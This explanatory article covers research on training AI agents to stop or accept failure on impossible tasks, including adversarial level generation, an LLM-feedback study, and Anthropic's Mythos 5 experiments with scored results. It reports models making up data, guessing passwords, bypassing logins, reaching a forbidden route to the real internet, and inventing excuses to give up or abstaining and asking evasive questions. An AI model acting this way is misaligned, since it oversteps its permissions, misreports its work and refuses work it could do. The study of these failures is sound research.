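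In the corner game, training with either adversary worked when only 1% of practice levels had the cheese outside the corner, while ordinary training needed about 10%. Some versions needed even less than 1%. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the cheese or the chests from the proxy. But it relied on a program that calculated the highest possible reward for each level, and developers of more complex systems will seldom have such a program.

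Without that program, the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level as an estimate of the best possible one. This worked badly in the game with keys, where the more advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. The levels that mattered had few chests, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. An adversary also can't replay a level that never comes up, so when no practice level separated the two goals, the more advanced adversary succeeded only if its random changes could create one.

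An earlier attempt, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 for cases where developers have no correct reward for the unusual levels. The researchers paused a maze agent's training after two thirds of its steps and showed GPT-4 some of its runs. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 identified that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, had GPT-4 compare pairs of runs, and trained a reward model on its choices. The agent finished its training in the original mazes with this reward. It generalised better than an ordinary agent for seven of the ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear, but no better when the cheese was always in the same spot.

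An adversary will find situations in which the agent should stop only if stopping earns more reward than continuing. If a task is impossible and the agent earns 0 whether it gives up or keeps trying, continuing has no regret. Developers therefore first have to decide how much reward a proper stop should earn.

### Training on impossible tasks

Anthropic has built training environments that reward a model for stopping when it should. It takes an environment meant to teach a skill and adds a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle.

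Training tasks that are impossible by accident can teach a model to keep going when it should stop or ask, and this method reverses that lesson. Some of Mythos 5's training tasks on mock websites had no available solution because of design flaws. While trying to complete them, the model made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords and bypassed logins. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the environments where it saw such behaviour.

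When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of a few environments that reward accepting failure. The company doubted their quality, had little evidence that they would help, and had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It therefore trained one version of the model with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and it became the final Mythos 5.

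Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave the environments out. In a later comparison, it continued training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a wider range of alignment environments. It then tested the models in 12 simulated scenarios, and a language model scored how biased their reasoning was, from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Median score | Mean score |
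|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint, midway through training | 6 | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |
| Final model | 4 | 4.1 |

The scores suggest that the additional training helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the impossible tasks, which were only one example of the alignment environments that Anthropic added. The final model's training had also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which may have made it more likely to continue without asking. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to draw out biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and its other released models, and a test selected partly because one version does badly on it is likely to make another version look better than it is.

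Among later models, Opus 5's median score fell from 5 early in reinforcement learning to 1 by the middle, and Mythos 5.1 also finished with a median of 1. Anthropic thinks updated environments account for the improvement. The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, because Anthropic changed many other things between models.

### When stopping pays too well

The fear of laziness was reasonable, even though Anthropic no longer thinks these environments caused much of it. Suppose an agent's first attempts at a task have failed, and it cannot tell whether the task is blocked or merely hard. It estimates a 10% chance that the task is blocked and, if it isn't, a 10% chance of succeeding with the rest of its budget. A correct stop and a success each earn 1 point. Stopping now has an expected score of 0.1, and carrying on has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the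 agent should give up even though the task is probably possible.

Clearer evidence of the obstacle removes much of this problem. If the agent checks its permissions and finds that it isn't allowed to edit a file, the chance that the task is blocked rises to nearly 100%. If the check shows no obstacle, the chance falls and the agent should carry on. A reward for stopping therefore works best when it also depends on whether the agent has confirmed the reason for stopping.

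Models can also learn to invent reasons to give up. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for mild forms of biased reasoning, a classifier flagged about 2% to 3% of episodes. In 18.6% of these, the model had made up an excuse to give up, for example by reconsidering a task it had called infeasible and then declaring it impossible after all. A grader that rewards accepting failure has to distinguish such excuses from real obstacles.

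Other training in 2026 had similar side effects. Training in *Honesty Is a Race* led to near-total abstention, and Cursor's Composer learned to ask evasive clarifying questions. Liang and colleagues, who also rewarded their model for identifying what was missing, did not have the abstention problem.

A model trained on impossible tasks may also learn a narrower rule than its developers intended. If every practice task contains an obstacle, a model that stops only at obstacles gets the same reward as one that stops where its permission ends. The two would behave differently when a forbidden route is open by mistake, as it was when Mythos 5 reached the real internet. Anthropic's scenarios included some of this kind, such as the chance to publish a harmful package, so the lower scores are some evidence that the training carried over. But the scores measured how the model reasoned, and a model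 may still cross a boundary even if it reasons about it more honestly.
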